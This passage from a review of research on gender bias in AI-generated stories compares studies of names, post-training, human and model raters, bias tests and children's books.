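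The studies also count gender differently. Chen and colleagues asked for a full name, which almost forces the model to choose a gender, whereas the animal prompt didn't require one. Asking GPT-4o to name the bear would show how much this matters. Requiring a name could account for the missing "it," but it probably couldn't turn a large male majority into a large female one. *Generating the Modal Worker* cites earlier research in which small changes to a prompt's wording altered which groups appeared.

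Alternatively, developers may have corrected the cases that critics complained about. For years, researchers tested language software on sentences about doctors and nurses, so developers had a reason to add female doctors. Finkley and colleagues chose animals partly because they expected developers to have overlooked them. Spillner likewise suggests that the people who rated answers during GPT-3.5's training may have rewarded female doctors and lawyers but not female butchers. Selective correction would explain both the surplus of women in prestigious jobs and the lack of female bears. But post-training would need to have different effects on different subjects, and so far researchers have tested its effect only on jobs.

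### What post-training changes

Chen and colleagues tried to test the explanation by comparing GPT-4o with GPT-2 XL, a model from before this kind of post-training became common. GPT-2 XL chose men in 82% of its stories. The comparison is weak evidence because the two models also differ in size and training text.

A better test compares the same model at different points in its training. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* (Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak, 2026) does this with OLMo 3 7B, whose developer publishes a copy of the model after each stage. The first copy, the base model, has only learned to continue text. The developer then trains it on examples of good answers, on pairs of answers in which one is better, and finally on tasks whose answers a program can check.

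The researchers asked each copy for short stories about people in 15 occupations without stating the characters' gender. They then compared the odds of a woman, meaning the number of women for each man. These odds were 2.31 times as high as the base model's after the first stage, 2.77 times after the second and 3.14 times after the third. If the base model had chosen women half the time for some job, the share of women would be 70%, 73% and 76% after the three stages.

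This supports the idea that post-training increases the share of women in stories about jobs, at least in one model. But the base model already overrepresented women relative to their share of the workforce in nearly all of the 84 occupations the researchers first considered. Post-training also left the ranking of jobs by share of women largely intact, with secretaries still far more likely than carpenters to be women.

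The researchers gave the base model the beginning of a narrative to continue, because it can't follow instructions, and gave the later copies a direct request. This change in the prompt could explain some of the jump after the first stage. The three later copies all got the same request, but the differences among them are small compared with the margins of error. The prompts also invited the model to fill in missing details such as "name, gender, ethnicity," which may have drawn attention to gender in a way that an ordinary request would not.

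The cause of the increase is unknown. Gadhia and colleagues searched the 2.1 million examples from the first stage and found only 7.7% more female words than male words. The examples that mentioned the occupations mostly associated them with men. If the model had copied these examples, the share of women should have risen only slightly or fallen.

OLMo 3 7B was also one of the six models in the animal experiment, where only 3.2% of its animals were feminine, so post-training didn't lead to many female animals, whatever its effect on women with jobs. Giving the animal prompts to all four copies of the model would show whether post-training introduced the use of "it" for animals, reduced the number of female animals, or had no effect on either.

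### A few favorite names

A model's favorite names could also skew the balance of male and female characters. In *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, Hamilton and Mimno (2026) collected 20,000 stories from four models using simple requests such as "write a story." The name Elias appeared in 26.5% of them, Mara in 16.7% and Elara in 13.1%. "Elias" was roughly 900 times as frequent in these stories as in a collection of recent English novels.

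If a model draws on so few characters, its choice of gender depends on which of them fits the request. A story about a lighthouse keeper gets Elias, a man, and a story about a successful child gets Sophie or Lily. The share of women in a particular job could then be close to 0% or 100% even if the model has no general preference for men or women, much like the all-or-nothing results in Spillner's study.

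The habit also seems to come from post-training. Hamilton and Mimno searched OLMo 3's post-training data for eleven of the favorite words, including the three names, and found at least one of them in only about 4% of the 78,958 stories. The proportion rose from 3.0% in the first stage to 8.0% in the second and 10.9% in the third. A small number of examples may have had a large effect on the model's writing, which could also explain why Gadhia and colleagues found so little in the first stage's word counts. But Hamilton and Mimno didn't record the characters' gender, so the link between the favorite names and the share of women remains a guess.

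## What human readers find, and whether the automatic measures agree

Most of the results so far come from programs that count words or language models that label stories. Neither method is good at following a plot. A program can count every "brave" in a story about a girl and still miss that a boy has to rescue her at the end.

Raffini, Macori and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Reading Approach to Gender Narrative Biases in AI-Generated Stories*, read 15 stories in full, five each from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. They prompted each model for a story of about 500 words with five characters, each with a fixed role and a physical and psychological description. They adapted the roles from Vladimir Propp, a folklorist who sorted the characters in folktales by what they do in the plot. Propp's hero is a man and the object of his quest is a princess, so the researchers renamed these roles "main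 character" and "desired character" to leave the gender open. The other roles are a villain, a helper and a dispatcher, who sends the main character on the quest.

The prompt didn't mention children and left the setting and tone open, so the stories are closer to short fantasy and crime fiction for adults than to bedtime stories.

These are the numbers of characters in each role, worked out from the percentages in the paper:

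| Role | Male | Female |
|---|---|---|
| Main character | 4 | 11 |
| Villain | 15 | 0 |
| Helper | 10 | 5 |
| Desired character | 7 | 7 |
| Dispatcher | 8 | 5 |

One desired character was an object, and two stories had no dispatcher. Overall, 61% of the characters were male, but without the villains there would be 29 male characters and 28 female ones.

Overall, 73% of the main characters were female, but Gemini and Claude chose a woman every time, while ChatGPT chose one in only one story out of five. Gemini also named its heroine Elara in all five stories. Hamilton and Mimno found that Elara is a favorite name in generated stories, so Gemini's five heroines may reflect one habit rather than five separate choices. By contrast with these mostly female leads, *'Virtually Absent'* (Nield, 2026) reported that models rarely include female characters in children's stories at all.

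The result for villains, all fifteen of whom were male, is stronger. If the chatbots made villains male 82% of the time, this would happen about one time in 20, so the true share for this prompt is probably higher. Stories from the same chatbot resemble one another, which weakens the evidence somewhat. The result also fits the finding by Masoudian and colleagues that models tend to choose men for unpleasant traits.

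### Beautiful women and damaged men

Raffini and colleagues found that the chatbots often described women as graceful, pale, slim or red-haired. Some women were small or injured, and the stories compensated by giving them inner strength, such as resilience or determination. Gemini emphasized beauty less than the other two and made some of its women physically strong.

The men were more often strong or rugged. Villains had scars, sharp faces or mechanical body parts. Men who weren't strong tended to be old, lame or misshapen, and often wise. Desired female characters had luminous eyes or an untouchable beauty, while desired male characters looked pale and tired.

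Men also had a wider range of personalities, from cruel and ambitious to gentle and altruistic, while women were nearly always empathetic, wise and resilient. Part of this difference arises because none of the villains were women, so the plots had no obvious place for a cruel woman.

The heroines were active characters who climbed ridges, crossed dangerous ground, confronted their enemies and made difficult moral decisions. The male heroes did more fixing, fighting and saving. But all four of them came from ChatGPT, while ten of the eleven heroines came from Gemini and Claude. The differences between male and female heroes in this sample could therefore be differences between ChatGPT and the other two chatbots.

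This problem affects the supporting roles less, because every chatbot wrote both men and women as desired characters. The women in that role were mostly companions, captives or sources of inspiration. The men more often protected or guided someone, though some were passive too. Female helpers gave warnings and advice, while male helpers also taught skills, planned strategy and sacrificed themselves.

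### Who rescues whom

Reading the stories adds most to counting when it comes to plot. In two of ChatGPT's four stories with a male hero, the hero rescues a woman, his sister in one and a love interest in the other. One of the women isn't grateful and tells him, "You didn't save me. You only broke the cage."

Gemini's stories all have a heroine, so they would score well on a simple count of female main characters. But in one, the heroine flees the villain and the man she desires saves her. In another, a mysterious messenger stops the final fight before the heroine can win or lose it. In a third, an aspiring artist takes her courage from a successful male artist. Claude's heroines protect a lighthouse, a library or documents that could expose the villain, often with help from expert women such as a naval historian or a police inspector. When the conflict turns physical, a man usually steps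 in to protect the heroine.

Only one of Gemini's stories reverses the rescue, with a female ship captain trying to save a man. She fails, and the villain kills everyone. Raffini and colleagues suggest that the ending implies the old pattern can't be overturned. A simpler explanation is that the prompt required every story to finish with a phase called "Catastrophe." In Gustav Freytag's model of drama, the term means the part in which the hero's fate is settled, but a chatbot could easily read it as "disaster."

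The main difficulty with close reading is that one reader can see a stereotype where another sees an ordinary sad ending. Raffini and colleagues don't report how often independent readers agreed, and the paper's counts are not entirely consistent. One table places the desired object in a Gemini story, while the text places it in a ChatGPT story.

Fifteen stories are enough to show that a story with a strong heroine can still end with a man saving her, but not how often that happens or whether it happens more in stories for daughters than in stories for sons. Researchers would need to record who solves the problem in many matched pairs of stories to find that out.

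A larger but less formal comparison, based on 112 story prompts given to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot, found a similar division. McKenna and Tshuma (2026) describe it in *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen*, an opinion article in the South African newspaper *Daily Maverick*. The men in the stories had plans, ambitions and futures, while the women had emotions, relationships and people to care for. This is close to the distinction between agency and communion, but it concerns adult characters. A newspaper article is also weaker evidence than a study with published ratings, because its writers may remember the most striking examples best.

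The two small Spanish studies that covered dedicated story apps can't show whether those apps treat daughters and sons differently, because neither used matched requests.

### Three readers and fifty pairs

Muthukumarana and colleagues selected 50 matched pairs from their bedtime stories, each with one story for a daughter and one for a son from the same model, narrator and country. Three people read both stories in each pair and compared them on five qualities. They scored each quality from −2 (much more in the first story) to +2 (much more in the second), with 0 meaning the two were about equal. The researchers told them to judge the whole story, including what the characters did, rather than individual words.

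The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ.

Here *D*ₒ is how much the readers' scores for the same pair differ, and *D*ₑ is how much they would differ if the scores were assigned at random. Large disagreements count more than small ones. Alpha is 1 if the readers always agree and 0 if their agreement is no better than chance. For agency, communion, ability and family, alpha ranged from 0.76 to 0.80, so the readers disagreed about a fifth to a quarter as much as chance would predict. For work and careers it was 0.85, but that figure covers only 13 pairs.

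This is good agreement for a literary judgment. But all three readers were native Sinhala speakers aged 18 to 25 with engineering backgrounds, so they may share stereotypes. If all three expected boys to take the initiative, they could agree and still be biased. Parents, or readers from another country, might judge the stories differently.

Muthukumarana and colleagues used the readers' ratings only to test the automatic measures. They don't report the average ratings, which would have shown whether the readers found more initiative in the sons' stories.

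### Where word counts match readers, and where they don't

For each pair, the researchers compared the middle of the three scores with the difference in word counts. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 if the two measures put the pairs in the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one order is the reverse of the other.

| Quality | What the readers looked for | Correlation with word counts |
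|---|---|---|
| Communion | kindness, care, cooperation, honesty, fairness | 0.67 |
| Agency | initiative, independent decisions, persistence, influence over events | 0.25 |
| Family | relatives, household tasks, caregiving | 0.12 |
| Ability | skill, understanding, planning, solving problems | 0.04 |

Careers are missing from the table because the career list matched only two words in all 100 stories.

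The correlation for communion is fairly solid, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.47 to 0.81. Some of the 50 pairs came from the same combination of model, narrator and country. When the researchers kept only one pair from each combination, 37 pairs remained and the correlation was still 0.60.

For the other three qualities, the confidence intervals include zero, but the true correlations may not be zero. With 50 pairs, a measured correlation of 0.25 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about zero to 0.5, so the agency list could be moderately good or useless. The ability list looks worse, since its true correlation is unlikely to be much above 0.3.

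Two invented sentences illustrate how a word count can go wrong:

- "The ice cracked, but Nora kept crawling until she could reach her brother's hand."
- "Tom was a confident, determined boy, and he slept until noon."

Nora does something brave and Tom does nothing, but Tom is described as "confident" and "determined", two of the words Nicolas and Bai used to build their list for assertiveness. The sentence about Nora has no adjectives that describe her character. A program would probably give Tom two points and Nora none, although a reader would rank Nora higher.

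Kindness may be easier to count because bedtime stories tend to mention it explicitly. A story about sharing often ends by telling the child that kindness matters or that the characters became friends. Children more often have to infer courage and skill from what happens. This would explain the pattern in the table, though Muthukumarana and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

The stories are also very short, with only about five agency words each. If those words occurred at random, two stories written for the same child would typically differ by about three of them. This noise in each pair lowers the correlation even if the word list is sound, though most of it cancels out in an average over more than 60,000 stories. But communion words are only slightly more frequent, at about seven per story, so their counts are nearly as noisy, and those counts still match the readers' judgments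 well. The word lists themselves must therefore account for much of the difference in how well the two counts match those judgments.

The word-count results are therefore not all equally trustworthy. Daughters' stories contain more communion language, which probably reflects a difference that readers would notice. Sons' stories contain 13% more words about ability, but this is poor evidence that the boys in them are more capable. The result for agency is more trustworthy than the one for ability but less than the one for communion.

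Muthukumarana and colleagues also tested their main measure of stereotyping, the balance between agency and communion. It had a correlation of 0.49 with the readers' agency scores minus their communion scores. That is respectable, but it doesn't show that the agency list measures agency well, because communion makes up half of the measure and could account for most of the agreement.

### A language model as judge

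A language model can follow a plot, so it might be able to replace both the word lists and the readers. Muthukumarana and colleagues gave the same 50 pairs and criteria to a model they call "GPT Astra-6," presumably OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and compared its scores with the readers' middle scores.

They used a weighted version of Cohen's kappa, in which a one-point disagreement counts a quarter as much as a four-point one. For agency, communion, ability and family, kappa between the model and the readers ranged from 0.18 to 0.36, where 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa and alpha are calculated differently, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but the model clearly agreed with the readers much less than the readers agreed with one another.

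The researchers don't say what kind of mistakes the model made. Its scores may have been biased toward one sex, which would distort any measurement of stereotypes. Or it may have reported small differences where the readers saw none, which would add noise but not bias. The average scores from the model and the readers would help show which happened.

The low agreement raises some doubt about the earlier studies in which a model labeled the stories, but the models in those studies had an easier task. Rooein and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list a hero's traits, and Ouyang and colleagues gave Qwen-3-14B a similar task. Finding the word "gentle" in a description is easier than deciding which of two stories shows more initiative. People also checked samples of those lists and found them mostly accurate. However, a list of adjectives has the same weakness as a word count, because a model that lists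 only traits stated in the text would find "confident" for Tom and perhaps nothing for Nora.

### Whether standard bias tests predict bias in stories

Developers usually check their models for gender bias with short standard tests, which take much less work than generating and reading stories. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2025) examined whether a model that does well on one of these tests also writes less biased bedtime stories.

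Their short test used unfinished sentences such as "accountant is." The researchers calculated how likely each model was to continue with a male word, such as "he" or "boy," and with a female one. The test covered 40 occupations, half held mostly by women and half mostly by men. They then asked each model at least 30 times per job for a bedtime story about a child who grows up to have that job. A story counted as male if more than half of its gendered pronouns were male.

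They scored both tasks in three ways. For each occupation, let *p*ₘ be the proportion of male results and *p*𝒻 the proportion of female ones. Let *p*ₛ be the proportion that match the stereotype for that job and *p*ₐ the proportion that go against it. Each score is an average over the 40 occupations:

- neutrality: the average of |*p*ₘ − *p*𝒻|
- skew: the average of *p*ₘ − *p*𝒻
- stereotype: the average of *p*ₛ − *p*ₐ.

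Three invented models show why one score isn't enough:

| Model | Neutrality | Skew | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the stereotype | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Makes everyone female | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Splits every job evenly | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second model has no stereotype by the last measure, although it never writes about a boy.

The researchers tested nine models: three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, four sizes of Google's Flan-PaLM, GPT-4 and Mixtral. They could run the short test on only the Llama 2 and Flan-PaLM models, because it needs probabilities that the providers of GPT-4 and Mixtral didn't give them. Across those seven models, the rank correlation between the short test and the bedtime stories was −0.07 for neutrality, 0.57 for skew and 0.36 for stereotype.

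Lum and colleagues also compared the short test with two other realistic tasks, describing imaginary customers and creating exercises for people learning English. The nine correlations (three scores for each of three tasks) ranged from −0.39 to 0.57 and averaged 0.12. Across the nine comparisons, the model that looked least biased on the short test was never the least biased of the seven on the matching realistic task. Random picks would miss all nine about a quarter of the time, so the short test did no better than guessing.

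None of the correlations was statistically significant, but with only seven models, that is weak evidence against a link. A rank correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant in a sample that small. The correlation for skew was 0.57, so the short test may still give some indication of whether a model's bedtime stories favor male or female characters. The study does show that nobody should assume such a link without checking, as the researchers also argue.

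Results on one realistic task didn't predict results on another either. The average correlation was 0.04 between bedtime stories and customer descriptions, and 0.06 between bedtime stories and English exercises. A model that writes balanced English exercises may therefore write unbalanced bedtime stories. Similarly, GPT-4o's results for animals were the opposite of its results for people at work.

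This study tested old models and measured only which gender goes with which job. It didn't compare stories for daughters with stories for sons. A short test of job stereotypes seems even less likely to predict differences between those stories, since it doesn't measure how a character behaves.

### Prompts that sound like a test

The wording of a prompt can also change how biased a model appears. In *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, Gao and Kreiss (2025) gave six openly available models descriptions of a person with a physical feature, such as a moustache or long hair, and calculated how likely each model was to use "he," "she" or "they" next.

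The researchers varied whether the prompts contained an instruction and whether they mentioned gender. The plainest version was "There is a person with long hair." A version with both began "Complete the following description while inferring the described person's gender." They also used word associations and two kinds of multiple-choice question.

They measured the effect of a change in wording as

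shift = ½ Σ |*P*₁(*g*) − *P*₂(*g*)|,

where *P*₁ and *P*₂ are the probabilities of a pronoun *g* under the two wordings, and the sum runs over the three pronouns. Suppose a change in wording lowers the probability of "he" from 60% to 40%, raises "they" from 10% to 30% and leaves "she" at 30%. The shift is then ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, because a fifth of the probability has moved from one pronoun to another.

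For most of the models, changing the prompt's wording shifted about half of the probability on average. Mentioning gender usually had a larger effect (about 0.6) than adding an instruction. When the prompt looked more like a test of gender bias, "they" consistently became more likely and "he" less likely, while the effect on "she" varied by model.

Gao and Kreiss then made small changes to two existing bias tests. In one, they put the words "Gender Bias Test:" in front of each question and left the questions and possible answers unchanged. The bias score of Google's Flan-T5-xxl fell from 0.80 to 0.19, and the score of the smaller Flan-T5-large changed sign, from 0.42 to −0.10.

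Gao and Kreiss point out that text about gender bias probably uses "they" more often than ordinary text does. A model that has learned this pattern would use "they" more often after the words "gender bias", whether or not it detected a test.

Gao and Kreiss's experiment didn't include stories, so its relevance to bedtime stories is uncertain. A request for a story for "my daughter" sounds like something a parent would write, and it names a gender without raising gender as a topic. Muthukumarana and colleagues' printed template would produce "my female child," which is more likely to sound like research. If that wording has the same effect as the prompts in Gao and Kreiss's experiment, stories for sons and daughters may differ more when real parents request them than they did in the study. Researchers could check this by running both wordings on the same models.

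There are two reasons to expect a smaller effect in stories. Llama 3.1 8B, which Muthukumarana and colleagues and Ouyang and colleagues both used to write stories, was much less sensitive to the mention of gender than the other models Gao and Kreiss tested. Lum and colleagues also tried ten wordings each of their short test and their bedtime-story prompt on the Llama 2 models, and the scores varied significantly less for the stories. But they made only mild changes, such as replacing "child" with "young person," so a prompt that openly raises the subject of gender could still have a larger effect.

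## Comparison with stories written by people

Language models learn to write from text that people wrote, so the differences between their stories about boys and girls could be copied from human authors. The differences could also be weaker or stronger than those in human stories. Testing this requires a comparison with human stories, which Muthukumarana and colleagues did not have in their study of sixteen models. They do not claim that models amplify human stereotypes.

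### Boys, girls and animals in published books

Published children's books are one possible benchmark. In *Gender in Twentieth-Century Children's Books* (2011), McCabe, Fairchild and colleagues counted the central characters of 5,618 American books from 1900 to 2000. The books were winners of the Caldecott award for picture books, mass-market Little Golden Books, and titles from the Children's Catalog, a guide for librarians. Males were central characters 1.6 times as often as females. The gap was widest from the 1930s to the 1960s.

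Animals were the most unequal group. Male animals had a central role in more than 23% of books in an average year and female animals in 7.5%, according to a summary on the blog Stephen's Lighthouse. By the 1990s there were 0.9 boys for every girl among central characters, but still almost two male animals for every female one. The researchers explained that publishers may have used animals to avoid the question of gender, but authors gave most of the animals a gender anyway, according to Florida State University's *From Peter Rabbit to Curious George* (2011). Finkley and colleagues suspect that AI developers similarly tried to be neutral and failed.

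*Sixty years of gender representation in children's books* (Casey, Novick and Lourenco, 2021) covers 3,280 books published between 1960 and 2020, each with a single male or female protagonist. In the last five years of that period, about 53% of the protagonists were male, or 1.12 for every female one.

The overall ratio was nearly balanced, but it varied widely with the type of character and the author's sex. Over the whole sixty years, human protagonists in fiction were about evenly split (0.95 males for every female), while non-human ones, which included toys and vehicles as well as animals, were male about three times out of four. Among human protagonists, men wrote about 2.95 males for every female, and women wrote 0.75. A model that wrote about 1.5 boys for every girl would therefore have a higher ratio of boys to girls than women authors did, and a lower one than men did.

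The Pudding's *Bears Will Be Boys* (2025) covers only the animals in about 300 picture books, roughly 30 for each decade since 1950 plus some older classics. It uses the books with the most ratings on Goodreads, so the sample reflects what is popular now. It classifies each animal's gender from the text alone, ignoring clothes such as bow ties. Of more than 800 animals, 66.1% were male and 31.3% female. Among the kinds of animal that appeared in at least ten books, only birds, ducks and cats were more often female than male, while frogs, wolves and foxes had the highest shares of males. Pigs were mostly male for decades, but several popular books since the late 1990s, such as *Olivia*, have had female pigs.

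These percentages leave out animals that the text refers to only by name or by a phrase like "the bear", so they can't show whether human authors avoid gender as often as models do.

Melanie Walsh, who worked on both this study and the experiment with models, offers an explanation in *Why are all the bears boys?* (Seattle's Child). She says authors usually think carefully about the gender of human characters but "almost let their guard down" with animals. That fits the contrast Casey and colleagues found between human and non-human heroes.

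In *What We Teach About Race and Gender*, Adukia, Eble and colleagues (2021) used AI to analyze the images in a century of award-winning children's books, and found that female characters appeared less often in the text than in the pictures. A word count would miss a girl who stands in the background of a picture but never speaks. The *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published a later version of the paper in 2023.

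Pictures can add stereotypes of their own. *Gender Roles in Chinese Children’s Picture Books* cites research finding that illustrators often gave female characters pink clothes, bows and jewelry and drew male characters as strong and rugged.

### Gendered words in popular picture books

In *What might books be teaching young children about gender?*, Lewis, Cooper Borkenhagen and colleagues analyzed the full text of 247 popular books for children aged five and under, about 200,000 words. In 142 of the books, the main characters were all male or all female, and in 94 of those (66%) they were male. This count doesn't show how authors describe the characters.

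The researchers had 339 adults rate 2,373 of the words on a scale from 1 (very masculine) to 5 (very feminine). A program then sorted the words into 100 groups by meaning. The adults gave feminine ratings to words about affection ("kisses," "tears"), communication ("listened," "explained") and school ("learning," "students"), and masculine ratings to words about tools, vehicles and professions ("judge," "sailor").

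These ratings show what adults associate with the words, regardless of whether the books use them for girls or boys. To connect words with characters, Lewis and colleagues averaged the ratings in each book, leaving out names, pronouns and words like "mom." The average was 3.07 for books with female main characters and 3.00 for those with male ones. The gap is small partly because most words in any book, such as "exactly," aren't associated with either gender.

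The difference was much clearer when 152 people read some of the books and listed the characters' traits. They were more than twice as likely to call male characters "playful" or "fun," and more than twice as likely to call female characters "caring" or "quiet." The more frequent use of "caring" for female characters resembles the extra communion in generated stories for daughters. But the 45 books in this test included 15 with especially feminine words and 15 with especially masculine ones, so the contrast may be larger than in typical books. The readers' own stereotypes may also have influenced the traits they listed.

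Lewis and colleagues also trained a program to represent each word by the words that tend to appear near it in the books. Words for women and girls were closer to "family" and "read," while words for men and boys were closer to "job" and "numbers." These associations were stronger than in an equally large sample of adult fiction. Another stereotype, that women are good and men are bad, did not appear.

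Adult fiction is a poor benchmark for judging whether a model amplifies stereotypes in children's stories. If the model's stories are more stereotyped than adult novels, the model might be exaggerating stereotypes or accurately imitating children's books.

### What characters do in fairy tales

Word averages also miss who does what to whom. Toro Isaza, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Are Fairy Tales Fair?*, extracted the events in 278 fairy tales for each character separately. Their program works in several steps:

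1. It collects all mentions of a character, including pronouns, and infers the character's gender from them.
2. It finds the verbs and records who performs each action and who is on the receiving end. In "The witch locked up the girl," the witch performs the locking and the girl receives it.
3. It assigns the verb to a type of event, so that "sweep" and "scrub" both count as cleaning.
4. It puts each character's events in the order in which they happen.

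In a check of 188 sentences, the program correctly identified the character's gender 97% of the time, the character's part in the event 87% of the time, and whether the event was important to the plot 73% of the time.

Male characters took part in 69% of the 33,577 events. To allow for this imbalance, the researchers used an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (female events of this type / other female events) / (male events of this type / other male events).

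A ratio of 3 means that the odds of an event being of that type are three times as high for female characters. For events more common among male characters, the researchers turned the fraction upside down. These are some of the largest differences among characters who performed the action:

| Event | More common among | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing or yielding | males | 11.0 | 4.1–11.5 |
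| Killing | males | 6.6 | 4.0–25.0 |
| Defying authority | females | 6.7 | 2.2–24.4 |
| Grooming | females | 5.0 | 2.5–11.5 |
| Cleaning | females | 3.9 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Cooking | females | 2.9 | 2.1–3.9 |

About a quarter of the 257 combinations of event and role differed significantly between the sexes. Chance alone would produce about one in twenty, so most of these differences are probably real.

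Some of the most striking ratios are based on very few events. The tales contain only 21 acts of defiance, and a split of 16 by female characters and 5 by male ones would produce a ratio of about 6.7. The ratio of 8.5 for men in battle comes from a category with just 14 events. The program also can't identify what a verb means in context, so it might count a girl who couldn't resist a cake as an act of defiance.

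The domestic chores and killing follow familiar stereotypes, but helping does not. In the fairy tales, male characters helped others more often than female characters, for instance by supporting their mothers or joining someone's quest. If the word counts in generated stories are a good guide to kindness, models don't reproduce this pattern. But a verb like "help" and an adjective like "kind" measure different things, because a heroine can be described as kind without helping anyone.

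The order of events also differed. Cleaning was about 12 times as likely to come just before getting or giving something for female characters as for male ones. This suggests that heroines may more often earn rewards through housework, although most pairs of events in the study occurred 11 times or fewer.

The program is freely available, and researchers could run it on matched stories for daughters and sons. Unlike lexicons, it would show what each character does.

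### People and models with the same prompts

In 2021, Lucy and Bamman made an early direct comparison by giving OpenAI's GPT-3 prompts from contemporary novels and comparing its stories with passages from those books. According to Finkley and colleagues' summary, GPT-3 mainly described feminine characters by their appearance and associated masculine ones with power. The study is mostly of historical interest because GPT-3 is long obsolete.

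Huang, Vishnubhotla and Rudzicz (2024) made a larger comparison in *The GPT-WritingPrompts Dataset*. They started with about 97,000 story ideas from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where users write stories based on one another's ideas. People had written 272,600 stories from these ideas, and the researchers used GPT-3.5 to generate another 206,226, asking for 500 words each that Reddit users would like. Neither this study nor Lucy and Bamman's was about children's stories.

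A program treated the most frequently mentioned character as the protagonist and used pronouns to determine the gender. A second program, COMeT, inferred what the protagonist was like, including traits that the text only implied. The researchers then turned each trait into a vector, as Rooein and colleagues did with their lists of attributes. To score a trait for control, for example, they first found the direction that leads from weak words to strong ones:

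axis = average vector of strong words − average vector of weak words.

The score is the cosine of the angle between the trait and this axis. Scores for power, positive tone and activity use the same method. For appearance and intellect, which had no list of opposites, the score is the trait's average similarity to the words on a single list.

Finally, they put all the scores on a common scale, on which 0 is the average of all the human and GPT stories and each unit is one standard deviation, a measure of how much the scores vary. The table shows the average for female protagonists minus the average for male ones, calculated from their results.

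| Quality | Human writers | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Appearance | +0.14 | +0.20 |
| Positive tone | +0.05 | +0.13 |
| Activity | −0.08 | −0.13 |
| Control | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| Power | −0.07 | −0.15 |
| Intellect | −0.04 | −0.07 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that people and GPT-3.5 have similar biases. All six differences go in the same direction, but all are larger for GPT-3.5, which suggests that it amplifies the biases somewhat. The researchers didn't test whether the differences are significantly larger for GPT-3.5 than for people.

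The gaps are small in both cases. If the scores follow a bell curve, a random human-written story about a woman would score higher for appearance than a random one about a man roughly 54% of the time, compared with 57% for GPT-3.5 stories.

GPT-3.5 also wrote less about everyone's looks. Although it widened the gap between the sexes, it described its female protagonists' looks less and gave them more control than human writers did for either sex. Its women had an average appearance score of −0.13, compared with 0.22 for men in human stories, and a control score of 0.37, compared with −0.47 for those men. Whether that counts as amplification depends on whether stereotyping means treating women differently from men or giving them little control in absolute terms.

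The comparison is fair in two respects, because people and GPT-3.5 responded to the same prompts and wrote stories of similar length. But the prompts for stories about women differed from those for stories about men. GPT-3.5 usually kept to the gender in the prompt, while people varied it more. If prompts about women mentioned beauty more often, GPT-3.5's larger gap could come partly from following the prompts. Using prompts that differ only in the character's gender would rule this out.

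The appearance and intellect scores are also the least trustworthy. The researchers tested their two scoring methods on words that people had rated for tone, activity and control. The axis method's scores had correlations of 0.71 to 0.79 with those ratings, compared with only 0.34 to 0.53 for the simpler method, which they used for appearance and intellect. The appearance list also came from words related to "beautiful" and "sexual," which would be a poor fit for bedtime stories.

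### Whether models amplify the male default for animals

In the experiment with talking animals, which is closer to children's stories, people and models completed almost the same sentence. This table compares the results with those for published books and leaves out animals without a gender. The figures from Casey and colleagues also include toys and vehicles.

| Who wrote the stories | Males for every female |
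|---|---|
| Authors of popular picture books (The Pudding) | 2.1 |
| Women authors (Casey and colleagues) | 2.3 |
| Readers who completed the sentence | 3.0 |
| Men authors (Casey and colleagues) | 4.2 |
| Six models, with the same setting as the readers | 11.3 |

Walsh told Seattle's Child that models "amplified the gender bias" in stories written by people. By this measure they did, and their stories showed more bias than even children's books written by men.

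The gap between the male and female shares of all animals, unlike the ratio, was only slightly larger for the models (28.8 percentage points) than for people (26.4), because the models wrote fewer animals of both sexes. The ratio better measures which sex an animal is likely to be when it has one, while the gap measures how many more stories have a male animal than a female one. For a parent who wants a daughter to hear about female animals, the relevant figure is the female share itself, which was much lower for the models.

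The gap also varied widely among models. With all four places combined, it was 63 points for GPT-5.1, more than twice the human gap, and 8 points for OLMo 3 7B, less than a third of the human gap. The place changed the average gap by about 15 points at most, so it can't explain such a large difference between models.

Models can also exaggerate one human pattern and reverse another, since GPT-4o underrepresented men in Chen and colleagues' stories about people at work.

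### Comparisons that look fairer than they are

In GPT-4o's simple stories for small children, 72% of the gendered words were male. In the fairy tales, 69% of events involved male characters, and in the picture books that Lewis and colleagues studied, 66% of the heroes with a clear gender were male. Because these percentages measure different things, their similarity is only weak evidence that GPT-4o copies children's literature.

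The comparison also depends on the age of the books. A model that made 60% of its heroes male would have a higher share of male heroes than the books from the last five years of Casey and colleagues' sample, but about the same share as the twentieth-century books. Neither period is the obvious choice for comparison, since parents still read old books to their children.

Differences in length can also distort a comparison. The books that Lewis and colleagues studied averaged about 820 words, while Muthukumarana and colleagues requested stories of 100 to 200 words. Avoiding an animal's gender, for example, is easier in a short text. Publishers also select and edit books, while researchers usually analyze whatever a model produces. A parent who rejects a dull or sexist story and asks for another is doing some of this selection, but the experiments don't include that step.

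### The books parents choose for sons and daughters

Writers rarely publish a book for one particular child, so published books have no exact equivalent of a request to write a story for "my daughter." The closest equivalent is the parent's choice of book, which Lewis and colleagues estimated from Amazon reviews. They searched reviews of almost all 247 books for words such as "son" and "niece" and calculated what share of these words were female. A review that begins "My son loves this book" would count toward a male audience.

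Books with more female characters tended to have more girls in their audience (a correlation of 0.53), and so did books with more feminine words in the rest of the text (0.37). Estimating the audience from reviews seems reasonable, because the results had a correlation of 0.58 with a survey of Canadian caregivers for the 103 books that appeared in both. But reviewers may be more likely to mention a daughter when a book seems meant for girls, which would inflate these correlations.

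The audience for books with female heroes leaned toward girls about twice as strongly as the audience for books with male heroes leaned toward boys. Books whose heroes had no clear gender also went to boys more often than to girls. Adukia and colleagues likewise found that people tend to choose books about characters who share their identity.

Human stories therefore already differ depending on who receives them, even when the author had no particular child in mind. A model that puts more girls and more feminine words into stories for daughters may be doing something similar to parents choosing a book. The audience study can't show whether the model does this more strongly than parents do, because it measured adults' ratings of all kinds of words, not agency or communion.

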